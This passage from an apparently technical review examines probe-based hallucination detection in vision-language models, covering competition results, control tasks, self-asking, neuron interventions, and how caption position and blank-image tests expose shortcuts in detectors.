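An earlier ensemble from the same university competed in the CRAG-MM challenge at KDD Cup 2025, where a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 point, and "I don't know" counted as 0. Nakamizo, Miyazato and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Multiple Hallucination Detectors Trained on VLLM Internal Representations*, averaged the outputs of 65 logistic regressions on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, 7 of them on hidden states and 58 on attention heads. The system replaced an answer with "I don't know" unless the average probability that it was correct exceeded 0.65. These are the results for single questions:

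| System | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20.7% | 5.8% | 73.5% | −0.528 |
| Filter on the answer's log-probability | 6.4% | 85.3% | 8.4% | −0.020 |
| 7 hidden-state detectors | 9.9% | 81.2% | 8.9% | 0.010 |
| 58 head detectors | 8.1% | 87.3% | 4.6% | 0.035 |
| All 65 detectors | 8.2% | 87.3% | 4.5% | 0.036 |

Filtering with the ensemble raised the share of given answers that were correct from 22% to 65%. It also did better than filtering on log-probability, which needs no hidden states. But it discarded 60% of the correct answers, and the system scored only 0.036 points per question, while a program that always answers "I don't know" would score 0. The system still placed fifth. Nakamizo and colleagues chose the detectors and the threshold on the public test questions, yet the system scored almost the same on the organisers' private ones, 0.036 and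 0.034 in the two single-question tasks.

Adding the hidden-state detectors to the head detectors barely changed the results. Alone, the hidden-state detectors did worse than the head detectors, but they also let more answers through, so a stricter threshold might have narrowed the gap.

FaithSCAN, by Tong and colleagues, combines three different kinds of signal instead of many similar ones: the model's uncertainty about each answer token, its intermediate representation of the image, and the image information after the model has aligned it with text. A small encoder processes each signal, and an attention step weighs the results for each answer.

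The argument for this design is that answers fail for different reasons. If the model mistakes a fork for a spoon, the problem should show in its representation of the image. If someone asks about the colour of a girl's earrings and she isn't wearing any, the model may represent the image well and still answer as if she were. Tong and colleagues report that FaithSCAN outperformed existing methods on four question sets and that the signals complemented one another. The patterns differed between the three model architectures they studied, so the weights learned for one model may not suit another.

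### Probes against judge models

The SHROOM-Visions competition gives a rare comparison between probes and full models trained to find errors. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 27 teams had to mark which characters in each response were hallucinated and name the type of error. The responses were in English, French, Italian and Chinese. Five vision-language models wrote most of them, and people wrote some of the test items. A probe in this competition usually reads hidden states from a model that is processing text it did not write.

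Ehsan and colleagues compared their probes with a committee of five vision-language models that they entered in the competition as judges. Four were fine-tuned on the competition's data, and one was prompted with examples. Each judge put markup around the words it classified as unsupported, and the committee flagged the characters that at least two judges had marked.

Their best probes combine layers, read the image tokens, and make several predictions at once: whether the response contains any hallucination, whether each token is hallucinated, where the marked passage starts and ends, and what type of error it contains. The first two predictions scale the score for each error type, so a token gets a high score only if the response also seems likely to contain a hallucination.

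The table gives averages over the four languages on Ehsan and colleagues' own test split. Correlation compares the predicted probabilities with the share of annotators who marked each character. Overlap is the number of characters that both the system and the annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked.

| System | Correlation | Correlation by error type | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
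| Probe on Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Probe on Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Single judges, lowest to highest | 0.42–0.47 | 0.35–0.41 | 0.38–0.43 |
| Committee of five judges | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

A probe on an 8-billion-parameter model located errors about as well as a typical single judge, though some of the judges had 24 or 27 billion parameters. The probe was weaker at naming the error type. The committee was better on every measure, and adding the probes to it didn't help, because the probes tended to make the same mistakes as the judges.

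All these scores look low partly because the annotators disagreed about what to mark. Of the characters marked as hallucinated, 80% to 86% were marked by only one of the three annotators.

The probe designs scored similarly, and Ehsan and colleagues conclude that performance depends more on the activations than on the probe's architecture. That fits the results for their more elaborate designs, where the extra predictions raised the 8B probe's correlation by only 0.01. It fits less well with their earlier finding that access to the image tokens brought a large improvement. The classifier's input seems to matter more than its number of layers.

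The English leaderboard shows the same pattern, although the teams differed in many other respects. A linear probe on frozen Qwen3-VL-8B reached a correlation of 0.31, and classifiers on layer 19 of a frozen Qwen3.5-4B reached about 0.43. A multilayer probe on Gemma 4 31B reached 0.49, but that team also fine-tuned the model. The judge committee of Ehsan and colleagues reached 0.53. Marking nothing scored 0.16, because about 16% of responses contained no marked error.

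In English, a tagger that used only the text, without the photograph, reached 0.35, slightly better than the linear probe. It was also ahead in French and, barely, in Chinese. The 95% intervals in English were 0.17 to 0.45 for the linear probe and 0.21 to 0.49 for the tagger, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Still, access to hidden states gave the linear probe no visible advantage over using the text alone.

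### Running cost

The size of the classifier hardly affects how fast a detector runs. Miyazato and colleagues measured an average of 2.5 seconds to generate an answer. Adding EnsemHalDet raised the total to 3.1 seconds when it used head outputs, 4.6 when it used hidden states and 5.2 when it used both. Almost all of the extra time went to collecting the internal states, while the classifiers took less than a thousandth of a second.

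Much of that delay probably comes from the software. SAPLMA reads only one hidden state at one token, yet it took 3.8 seconds in the same test, longer than a detector that reads several layers. Samuel and colleagues report that generation with UniProbe takes only 1.06 times as long as usual, even though it also replaces the tokens it flags. The committee at SHROOM-Visions needs five passes through large models for each response, so a probe is the obvious choice when computing time is short.

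The number of labelled examples is a more serious limit. A detector with 134 million weights is very large for a few thousand annotated answers, even though it is small beside a model with 7 billion. With so little data, a linear probe on compressed states is a sensible starting point, and a larger detector should have to beat it on held-out images.

### What a strong classifier reveals about the model

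In the spoon and mug example, the hidden state contained the word and the content of the photograph as separate numbers. The small network detected the mismatch perfectly by comparing the two numbers itself. Nothing in the state showed that the model had made the comparison. If a linear probe had succeeded, the model would already have computed the mismatch and represented it along some direction in the state, where its later layers could use it.

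The more a detector can compute, the less its success reveals about the model. UniProbe takes in the states of image patches and has its own vision transformer, so it could in principle work out what the photograph shows and check the caption against it. Its high scores would then show only that the model's internal states contain a usable description of the photograph, which is unsurprising. The detector would still be useful for catching errors, but its scores would not be good evidence that the model "knows" its answer is wrong.

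A linear probe is better evidence, but it too can succeed by relying on the wording. One check is to train a comparable classifier on the text alone. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) did this for detectors that take a graph of correlations between neurons as input. On all three models tested, the detectors beat linear probes trained on averaged word vectors of the question and answer. The paper presents this as evidence that the graphs contain relevant information, and does not present the detectors as competitive. Averaged word vectors are a weak control, though, because they ignore word order, and a stronger text-only classifier might have narrowed the gap. Ehsan and colleagues leave open whether their own probes reveal anything about how hallucinations arise or merely exploit surface features of the language.

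## Whether the hidden states hold knowledge that the answer leaves out

Suppose a model mentions a spoon in its caption of the kitchen counter, and a probe correctly flags the word. It is tempting to conclude that the model knew there was no spoon and wrote the word anyway. But a hidden state can help predict an error without containing anything about spoons, and it can contain the fact that there is no spoon without this affecting the text. These are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence:

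| Claim | What it means for the spoon | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The error is predictable | States at hallucinated words differ from states at correct ones | A probe that beats simple baselines on new images |
| The model represents the absence | Some state depends on whether the photograph shows a spoon, even when the text mentions one either way | A probe trained to detect the object, which stays right when the answer is wrong |
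| The model uses that representation | Changing this part of the state changes the answer | An intervention, compared with equally large changes elsewhere |

Nearly all the results so far support only the claim that errors are predictable. For an object mention, "hallucinated" and "absent from the image" are the same training label, so a probe can score well by detecting anything that tends to accompany absence, such as hesitant wording. Correcting errors depends on stronger claims about what the hidden states contain. A better way of reading the states could correct the text if they contain the right answer, but if they contain the wrong one, the model's processing of the image has to change.

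Information can be easy to decode and still have little effect on what the model writes. *CueClash* (2026) tested how well vision-language models judge positions in three dimensions. A linear probe on the vectors that enter Qwen3-VL's language model recovered depth with an R² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. The model did much worse when it had to draw a map of the scene or answer questions about it.

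### Control tasks

A probe with thousands of weights can also learn things that have little to do with the property in its labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this, using probes that identify parts of speech. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it for every occurrence, so "walk" might count as an adjective throughout. A language model's hidden states can't contain these made-up tags, so a probe can learn them only by recognising the words. The check compares the two scores:

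selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A control task for object mentions could label each word by coin flip, so that every "spoon" might count as hallucinated and every "mug" as real. Suppose a probe is right on 90% of mentions with the real labels and 85% with the coin-flip labels. Its selectivity, the difference between the two, is 5 points, and memorised words could explain much of the 90%. If it reached only 55% on the control task, it could hardly memorise words, and the 90% would have to come from something else. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small networks of similar accuracy, which is another reason to start with a linear probe.

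*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the two tasks differ in more than their labels. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, so the best way to solve the control task is simply to memorise each word's tag. The difference between the scores therefore partly reflects how hard each task is.

The random labels also need a pattern that a probe could learn. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) shuffled the labels of individual examples for probes on LLaVA-NeXT, and accuracy fell to between 5% and 25%, depending on the task. But no classifier can predict randomly shuffled labels on images it hasn't seen, so a probe that relied entirely on a shortcut would have passed the same check.

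Control tasks can also reproduce other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which states from a text-only model's chain of reasoning would lead it to the right answer. States from early positions did so more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. One control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still learn which positions do well, so the real probe's advantage over it must come from differences between states at the same position. That advantage averaged 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

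The same method would suit captions, where hallucinated objects tend to come late. A researcher could shuffle the labels among mentions at similar positions, or among mentions of the same word. Each control task rules out only the shortcut it imitates, so a probe can pass the same-word test and still rely on position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, is therefore too generous in treating high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

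### A dog behind a black box

A researcher can show that a model represents an object's absence by training a probe to detect the object and testing it where the model tends to answer wrongly. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this with LLaVA-1.5-7B, for dogs only, in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*. They asked the model "Is there a dog in the image?" about 7,000 COCO photographs, half of which contained a dog. They then trained linear probes to predict whether each photograph contained a dog, regardless of the model's answer.

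The test used another 177 photographs with the dog in each covered by a black patch, so the right answer was always no. The probes read averages over all image tokens or all text tokens at layers 1, 16 and 32, as well as the vectors from the image encoder and the projection. For image features, accuracy fell with depth from 100% to 94.92%, which is 9 mistakes for the deepest image-token probe. The model's own answers were right 80.79% of the time, with 34 mistakes.

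This is fairly good evidence that the states reflect the dog's absence. The probes learned from ordinary photographs, so they could not have learned that a black patch means a missing dog. But "no dog" was the right answer for every test photograph, so a probe biased towards that answer would also do well. The patch itself could cause such a bias by making the image unlike any of the training examples with dogs. Covering something else in the photograph and leaving the dog visible would test for this.

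The patch also makes the absence unusually easy to detect, since it removes the whole animal. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) used photographs with one essential part of an object edited out. Three object detectors, searching for the part by name, distinguished the edited photographs from the originals with AUROCs of only 0.49 to 0.64. Success with black patches is therefore weak evidence of success with absences like these.

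Li and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in the output layer, the matrix that turns the final hidden state into word probabilities, but their comparison doesn't establish this. The 94.92% comes from a probe on hidden states averaged over the image tokens, whereas the output layer receives only the final layer's state at the last token. The information could be lost before it reaches that state. In the deeper layers, probes on text tokens did better than probes on image tokens, but they also averaged over many positions.

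*Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows how much the position can matter. The model had to say which of two objects in a scene was closer. In one set of difficult rendered scenes, a readout from the states that represent the objects was right in 99.0% of cases, while the Qwen model under study answered 42.8% correctly. At the last token, probes generally identified the closer object at about chance level, but they predicted the correct answer letter with up to 91.3% accuracy. The last token therefore contained information about the correct option in a different form from the object states, and a probe trained for one form would have missed the other.

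The dog probe also has a simpler task than the output layer. It learned one distinction from about 6,000 labelled photographs and has its own threshold, whereas the output layer is used for every question. On POPEv2, Li and colleagues' wider set of 1,000 questions about masked and unmasked objects, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes 73% of the time, although yes was correct only 50% of the time. Some of the gap between probe and model may therefore arise because the model's threshold for answering yes is too low. Comparing the probe's AUROC with that of the model's yes probability, on masked and unmasked photographs together, would show how much.

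Retraining only the output layer gives more direct evidence. It raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPEv2 from 72% to 83%, so the final hidden state must contain enough information for better answers than the model originally gave. But accuracy rose from 49% to 84% on masked objects, where the correct answer is "no", and fell from 95% to about 82% on visible ones. A simple shift towards "no" could produce much the same pattern. Even if the new output layer uses the state better, it may be compensating for a bias that earlier layers introduced.

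A similar gap appears in single neurons. *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (2025) identified neurons that become highly active when a question mentions something the image doesn't show, yet the models remained unlikely to answer "No" to such questions.

### When the internal estimate is wrong too

In the dog experiment, the hidden states were mostly right, and the answers were wrong more often than the states were. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models*, looked for cases where the states are wrong. They had LLaVA describe COCO images and trained a linear probe to estimate which objects are in each image. The probe reads a single token's states from all layers at once and gives one probability for each kind of object.

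In an example from Tan and colleagues, a person rides a skateboard and the photograph contains no bench. The probe gives "bench" a high probability at some of the image tokens, and LLaVA's description later mentions two benches. The image tokens come before the prompt and the description, so the text can't have influenced their hidden states. Tan and colleagues conclude that the error may begin when the model processes the image. This differs from their introduction, which attributes a hallucinated fork to the model having already written "knife".

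The probe's labels make the example hard to interpret. Tan and colleagues labelled an object as present if LLaVA's description mentioned it, whether or not it was in the photograph, so the probe learned to predict what LLaVA will write. If LLaVA often adds benches to its descriptions of skate parks, the probe can give a high bench score to a hidden state that represents a skate park but no bench.

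Tan and colleagues also illustrate the finding with a single conversation, which shows that such a case can occur but not that it is common. A stronger test would use the real labels from the dog experiment, applied to objects that the model invents in ordinary photographs. If a probe trained on real benches also indicated a bench in the skateboard photograph, the internal estimate would be wrong. If it indicated no bench, the hidden states would contain a correction that the description left out. Counting both outcomes over many images would show how often each kind of error occurs. The two papers' results could well both be true, but of different images.

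### Answers that would be the same without the image

The model may sometimes make little use of the image. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) studied answers that sound as if they came from looking at an image but don't depend on it. They tested Ovis2.5-2B and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, which is larger than most models in this research, on medical and university-level questions.

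The model was asked each question once with the image and once without. Its answer with the image was labelled a "mirage" if both answers were the same and used similar wording, and "non-mirage" if the model had said it couldn't answer when the image was missing. Cases where the model answered confidently both times but differently were left out, because it was unclear whether the image caused the change. The label measures dependence on the image, and a mirage can be correct, so a probe trained on this label isn't a hallucination detector.

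Mirages might also differ from other answers in their wording. To reduce this problem, Ben-Levi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times and looked for questions where some versions produced a mirage and others didn't. This gave them pairs of responses to nearly the same question about the same image. They trained linear probes on the hidden states and, for comparison, a simple classifier on the words in the response. These are the accuracies for the three question sets combined:

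| Model and training examples | Linear probe | Words only |
|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, pairs | 72% | 65% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, pairs | 61% | 52% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, all examples | 71% | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, all examples | 59% | 73% |

With paired training, the probes beat the word classifier by 7 to 9 points on a task where guessing scores 50%. This suggests that the hidden states contain information about image dependence that the words don't. The evidence is modest, though, because Ovis had only 164 paired examples. With training on all examples, the word classifier did better, so those probes give no evidence that the states hold information beyond the wording. Ben-Levi and colleagues take this to suggest that probes trained on all examples pick up textual cues.

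Another version of the probe used the difference between the hidden states with and without the image. With paired training, it reached 92% for Ovis and 77% for Qwen. The labels also came from comparing the model's behaviour with and without the image, which makes these scores less impressive. If the two responses are nearly the same, the states computed from them should be similar too, so the probe may be detecting little more than the similarity used to label a response a mirage.

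Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that mirages have two causes. In some, the question's text points to the correct answer. In others, the model forms false visual content and answers as if it had seen it, which would resemble the imagined bench. Their evidence, which they call correlational, is that the question sets differ. Probes did best on radiology questions, where the question text lowered Ovis's average log-probability for the correct answer by 0.41 compared with an empty prompt. On the university-level questions, the text raised that average by 1.20. The radiology mirages therefore can't come mainly from text that points to the correct answer, but they could still come from a tendency to give the most common diagnosis.

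### Asking the model about its own caption

Self-asking tests for the same knowledge without a probe. After the model mentions a spoon in a caption, the system shows it only the image and asks, "Is there a spoon in this image?" Wang and Lai found that LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B answered "no" for 44% to 62% of the objects they had hallucinated. The probability of a "yes" answer separated real from hallucinated objects with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95.

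For about half of the hallucinations, then, the model can use the image to answer correctly when asked directly. This is better evidence of usable knowledge than a probe's score, because the model produces the answer itself, without a trained classifier. But it doesn't show that the knowledge was present while the model was writing the caption. The question names the spoon, so the model can look for spoon-like patches from the start, whereas in the caption it first had to choose a word.

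The text already written could also lead the model to mention objects that it later rejects. Wang and Lai tested this by placing the caption, up to the mention of the object, before the question. The model then said yes to only 14% to 24% of the hallucinated objects it had previously rejected. The earlier text explains some of the contradictions but probably not most of them, although the test also changed the format of the conversation.

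The hidden-state scorer in CLOSE, a linear probe trained without human labels, did worse than self-asking for all four models. These are the AUROCs on COCO development images:

| Model | Hidden-state scorer | Self-asking | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.873 | 0.896 | 0.919 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.893 | 0.941 | 0.952 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.890 | 0.949 | 0.961 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.845 | 0.934 | 0.943 |

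The missing labels explain only part of this. The labelled probe on layer 20 of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.929, still below self-asking. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, averaged over COCO and AMBER, the labelled probe and self-asking were about equal, at 0.919 and 0.916. A more powerful classifier might do better, but on this evidence a linear probe reveals no more than asking the model does.

The probe does, however, pick up information that self-asking misses. Wang and Lai grouped LLaVA-1.5-7B's mentions by the probability of yes, so that self-asking gave nearly the same verdict on every mention in a group. Within these groups, self-asking had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.77, and adding the probe's score raised this to 0.65 to 0.86. The probe was especially useful for hallucinations that the model confirmed when asked. Across the four models and two datasets, it ranked 68% to 82% of these hallucinations among the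 riskiest 35% of mentions, compared with only 17% to 29% of the real objects that the model confirmed.

The overall gain is small because most mentions are easy to judge by self-asking alone. On test images, the combination beat self-asking by 0.008 to 0.023 AUROC for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. On the development captions that each of the four models generated for 1,000 COCO images, the combination missed 22 fewer hallucinations in total than self-asking while rejecting the same number of mentions (95% interval 6 to 39). On AMBER it missed 8 fewer, which could be chance.

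It is unclear whether the extra information is about the photograph. The scorer reads a state from inside the caption, so its score can reflect how late the word comes. The separate question contains no caption, so it doesn't reveal the word's position. The scorer may catch some hallucinations that self-asking misses only because those objects are named near the end of the caption. The within-group comparison would also have to hold position constant before it could count as evidence that the model has visual knowledge its answer leaves out.

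### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, combined probes with interventions on LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They trained the probes to predict whether an answer to a POPE question would be correct. At the best layer, the AUROC was 0.956 for LLaVA, 0.738 for PaliGemma and 0.971 for Qwen2-VL.

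Two other results in the study give reason for some caution about these scores. A linear probe on LLaVA's last layer reached only 0.620, and the drop from good layers to the last one is much larger than in other studies. Agreement among ten sampled answers predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.8, while the model's probability for its answer reached only about 0.54. For a yes/no question, agreement among samples should be little more than a noisy estimate of that probability, so the measurements may not be comparable.

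For the interventions, Mann and colleagues trained a sparse probe, which gives most of the numbers in the hidden state a weight of zero. They call each of these numbers a neuron. They then switched off the neurons with the largest weights, or randomly chosen ones, and let the model answer again:

| Model | Neurons switched off | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5 chosen by the probe | 54.5% | 52.5% |
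| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5 random | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 10 chosen by the probe | 97.0% | 96.3% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 1,000 random (49% of the layer) | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 10 chosen by the probe | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 2,000 random (56% of the layer) | 55.0% | 57.0% |

Mann and colleagues conclude that LLaVA concentrates its reliability signal in a small, fragile group of late neurons, while the other two models spread theirs widely. Comparing chosen neurons with random ones is the right test for LLaVA, but the 2-point difference amounts to four answers out of 200. They also report that accuracy on object-identification questions fell from 100% to 91.7%, which could mean one wrong answer among 12 questions or four among 48.

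The results for the other models are harder to interpret. Switching off neurons had no effect, which could mean either that the information is spread widely or that the model doesn't use those neurons. Qwen2-VL also started at 55% accuracy, which is close to guessing if these were yes/no questions, so it had little accuracy to lose. It scored 87.4% on POPE elsewhere in the study, and repeating the test on questions it can answer would be more informative.

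The average activation of one LLaVA neuron differed by 27 between correct and incorrect answers, against about 3 for the next-ranked neurons. When Mann and colleagues forced the neuron to an extreme value of 100 or −100, accuracy didn't change. The neuron helps a probe predict errors, but the model either doesn't need it or has the same information elsewhere.

The sharpness of a model's attention on one part of the image had almost no correlation with whether its answer was correct (0.001 and −0.012 for two measures of sharpness). But hiding the 30% of image patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8 points for LLaVA and 11 for PaliGemma, so the models evidently use what is in those patches.

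Switching neurons off also can't show what they represent. If accuracy falls, the neurons mattered for answering, but they might carry the meaning of the question instead of the absence of a spoon. Mann and colleagues list this kind of limit and suggest activation patching, which copies a state from one run of the model into another. If the model wrongly answers yes for a photograph without a spoon, a researcher could copy in a state from its run on a similar photograph where it correctly answers no. If the answer changes, the copied state contained something the model uses.

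Even then, the state might carry only a tendency to say no. To check for this, the same change should leave the answer about the visible mug alone and turn a no into a yes when the question is whether the counter is free of spoons. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) used probes that read the state at the last prompt token. They could identify which items belonged to the correct solution more accurately than they could predict whether the model would answer correctly. The paper does not conclude from this that the model had already solved the task internally, and it goes on to test whether replacing states can correct a wrong decision.

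## Shortcuts that raise detection scores

A probe learns anything in its input that helps predict the labels, including clues unrelated to the photograph. One of the strongest of these clues is how late the caption mentions an object. A detector that relies on it can do well on a standard test set but fail when the model mentions objects in a different order.

### Why hallucinated objects come late

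A model asked to describe the kitchen counter in detail might begin with the counter, the sink and the mug, return to the mug to describe its colour, and finish with "There are also a few other items, such as a spoon and a bottle." If the spoon is invented, it is typical of hallucinated objects because it appears only once, near the end of the caption.

In all six open-weight models Chen and colleagues studied, objects mentioned later in a caption were more likely to be hallucinated, possibly because models describe large, obvious objects first and leave until later the small ones, which are harder to recognise. A model may also infer new objects from those already in its caption. The pattern was strongest in LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP and weaker in Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL2-8B and Gemma-4-E4B-it.

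Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) found in *HaloProbe* that captions usually mention a hallucinated object only once but often repeat correct ones. This is probably because captions tend to repeat the main objects in a picture, and hallucinated objects are rarely among them. Repetition can help a detector only if the test includes repeated mentions. Chen and colleagues, and Wang and Lai for CLOSE, scored only the first mention of each object, so position is the main concern in those studies.

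### Token position as a detector

To see how far position alone can go, Chen and colleagues used it as a detector. If "spoon" starts at the 85th token of the caption, its risk score is 85. This token-position baseline ignores the photograph, the model's internals and even which object the word names. They compared it with five scores computed from the model's internals:

- Internal Confidence (IC) applies the logit lens to the hidden states of the image patches. The risk is high if no patch gives the object's name a high probability at any layer.
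- Contextual Lens (CL) compares the word's hidden state with those of the image patches. The risk is high if even the most similar patch is not very similar.
- GLSim also measures similarity, but averages two comparisons: one with the last token of the prompt and one with the patches most likely to show the object.
- SVAR adds up the attention from the word to the image over a range of layers. Less attention means more risk.
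- PAS adds up the attention from the word to the caption so far. More attention means more risk.

All five are fixed formulas with a few settings, such as the layer, and not trained probes. These are the AUROCs on captions of 5,000 COCO images:

| Model | Token position | IC | CL | GLSim | SVAR | PAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.832 | 0.748 | 0.823 | 0.828 | 0.814 | 0.834 |
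| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.834 | 0.786 | 0.793 | 0.835 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.885 | 0.881 | 0.867 | 0.863 | 0.887 | 0.891 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.739 | 0.691 | 0.674 | 0.647 | 0.793 | 0.771 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.770 | 0.771 | 0.696 | 0.792 | 0.810 | 0.788 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 0.722 | 0.698 | 0.539 | 0.802 | 0.762 | 0.749 |
| Average | 0.797 | 0.762 | 0.732 | 0.795 | 0.813 | 0.812 |

On average, counting tokens works better than three of the five formulas and is less than 0.02 behind the other two. Dividing the position by the caption's length raises its average to 0.805. Position does less well on AUPRC, where it averages 0.455 and beats only CL, while the best formula reaches 0.504. It therefore ranks mentions well overall but is less good at picking out the few most likely to be wrong.

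The strength of this baseline depends on the images as well as the model. On Objects365, which has labels for many more kinds of object, position averaged 0.660, and the five formulas ranged from 0.618 to 0.714. For Qwen3-VL-8B on the same dataset, position was close to guessing at 0.568, while SVAR reached 0.715. The baseline can still be strong with a newer model. On COCO captions from Qwen3.5-9B, position scored 0.783 and the best formula scored 0.797.

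### Removing and replacing the earlier sentences

Similar scores don't prove that a formula relies on position. It might detect missing visual evidence, which is also more common late in the caption. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the position of objects and checked whether the risk scores changed too.

They chose objects mentioned in the fifth sentence of a caption or later and deleted all the earlier sentences. This moves the object close to the start, but it also removes the earlier description of the scene. In a second version, they kept the object's position roughly the same and replaced each earlier sentence with one of similar length that fits almost any photograph, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced."

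If a formula relies on position, deleting the sentences should lower its risk score, but replacing them with filler should hardly change it. If deletion lowers the score by 1.00 and replacement lowers it by 0.07, the lost content accounts for 7% of the drop and position accounts for the other 93%.

For LLaVA-1.5-13B, position explained about 20% of the drop for CL, 67% for GLSim, 93% for SVAR and 98% for PAS. IC uses only the image patches, which come before the caption, so editing the text can't affect it.

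The results for SVAR and PAS make sense because a head's attention weights add up to 1, so a longer caption leaves less attention for the image. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over 600 image and prompt tokens and the caption so far. A 20-token caption receives 20/620 of the attention, or about 3%, while a 150-token caption receives 150/750, or 20%. PAS rises and the attention to the image that SVAR measures falls, although nothing about the object has changed. Real heads don't spread their attention evenly, but the caption and the image still share a fixed total.

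In Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL2-8B and Gemma-4-E4B-it, the formulas depended less directly on position. Scores based on the probability of the output word moved in the opposite direction or did not change. Removing the earlier sentences makes "spoon" less probable, which raises its estimated risk.

### The blank-image test

The blank-image test checks more directly whether a detector depends on visual evidence. The model processes the same caption again with a plain grey image in place of the photograph, and the detector scores the same object mentions. The labels still refer to the original photograph. A detector that depends on visual evidence can no longer distinguish real objects from hallucinated ones, so its performance should fall to chance.

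Chen and colleagues measured this with AUPRC. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, the results line up with those of the editing test:

| Score | Share of the drop explained by position | AUPRC with a grey image |
|---|---|---|
| IC | no drop | at or below chance |
| CL | 20% | just above chance |
| GLSim | 67% | just above chance |
| SVAR | 93% | almost unchanged |
| PAS | 98% | almost unchanged |

SVAR measures attention to the image, but it works about as well when the image is blank. Its score apparently depends on how much attention the image positions receive, and hardly at all on the image's content.

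Some detectors did perform worse without the photograph, namely SVAR on Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-4-E4B-it, and PAS on InternVL2-8B. But SVAR was less sensitive to the image on the newer Qwen3.5-9B than on Qwen3-VL-8B. Each combination of detector and model therefore needs its own test.

If a detector still performs well when a grey image replaces the photograph, it doesn't need the photograph for its score, although it might be using the meaning of the caption as well as position. A fall to chance is harder to interpret because the detector may have relied on visual evidence, but a grey image is also an unusual input that could disturb the hidden states in other ways.

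Chen and colleagues also used the grey image to sort the hallucinations. If the model would still write "spoon" at that point without the photograph, the error probably comes from linguistic expectations. On such errors, all five formulas beat the scores based on output probabilities, by 0.12 to 0.24 in AUPRC. They had no consistent advantage on hallucinations that depend on the image, such as mistaking a knife handle for a spoon.

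### Asking for small objects first

Position helps detection only when the model describes things in the usual order. Chen and colleagues changed the order by asking for the smallest and least obvious elements before the prominent objects. A blind person using a model to describe their surroundings might reasonably ask for this order.

With this prompt, LLaVA-1.5-13B hallucinated much earlier in its captions. To keep the comparison fair, Chen and colleagues scored only objects that appeared in both the old and the new caption of an image. SVAR and PAS fell to near chance and did worse than IC, CL and GLSim. Position was no better than the output probabilities at detecting hallucinations. The drop was also marked for the other LLaVA model and InstructBLIP, but smaller for the three newer models.

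The opposite instruction, to start with the most obvious objects and then move on to background details, raised the average AUROC of position from 0.797 to 0.809. A test set made with one standard prompt can't show this effect, because its captions all follow much the same order.

### How attention can point both ways

Position can also mislead researchers about what a signal means. Zohrabi and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5-7B and 5,000 COCO images to test the common assumption that a model pays less attention to the image when it hallucinates. When they compared objects at the same position, hallucinated ones usually got as much attention as correct ones, or more. The assumption appeared to hold when they averaged over all positions, because correct objects then got more attention.

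A reversal like this is called Simpson's paradox. It is easiest to see with invented numbers:

| | Correct objects | Hallucinated objects |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the image, early in the caption | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Attention to the image, late in the caption | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Share of objects that appear early | 80% | 20% |
| Average attention | 0.26 | 0.16 |

Hallucinated objects get slightly more attention than correct ones both early (0.32 versus 0.30) and late (0.12 versus 0.10). But 80% of hallucinated objects come late, where all words get little attention, while 80% of correct objects come early. Average attention is therefore lower for hallucinated objects (0.2 × 0.32 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.16) than for correct ones (0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.26). A detector that uses average attention would appear to detect a lack of visual grounding, but it would mostly detect that an object was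 mentioned late.

Hallucinated objects got more attention than correct ones at the same position, mostly because of repetition. The first mention of an object gets more attention than later mentions, and hallucinated objects are more often first mentions. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference largely disappeared.

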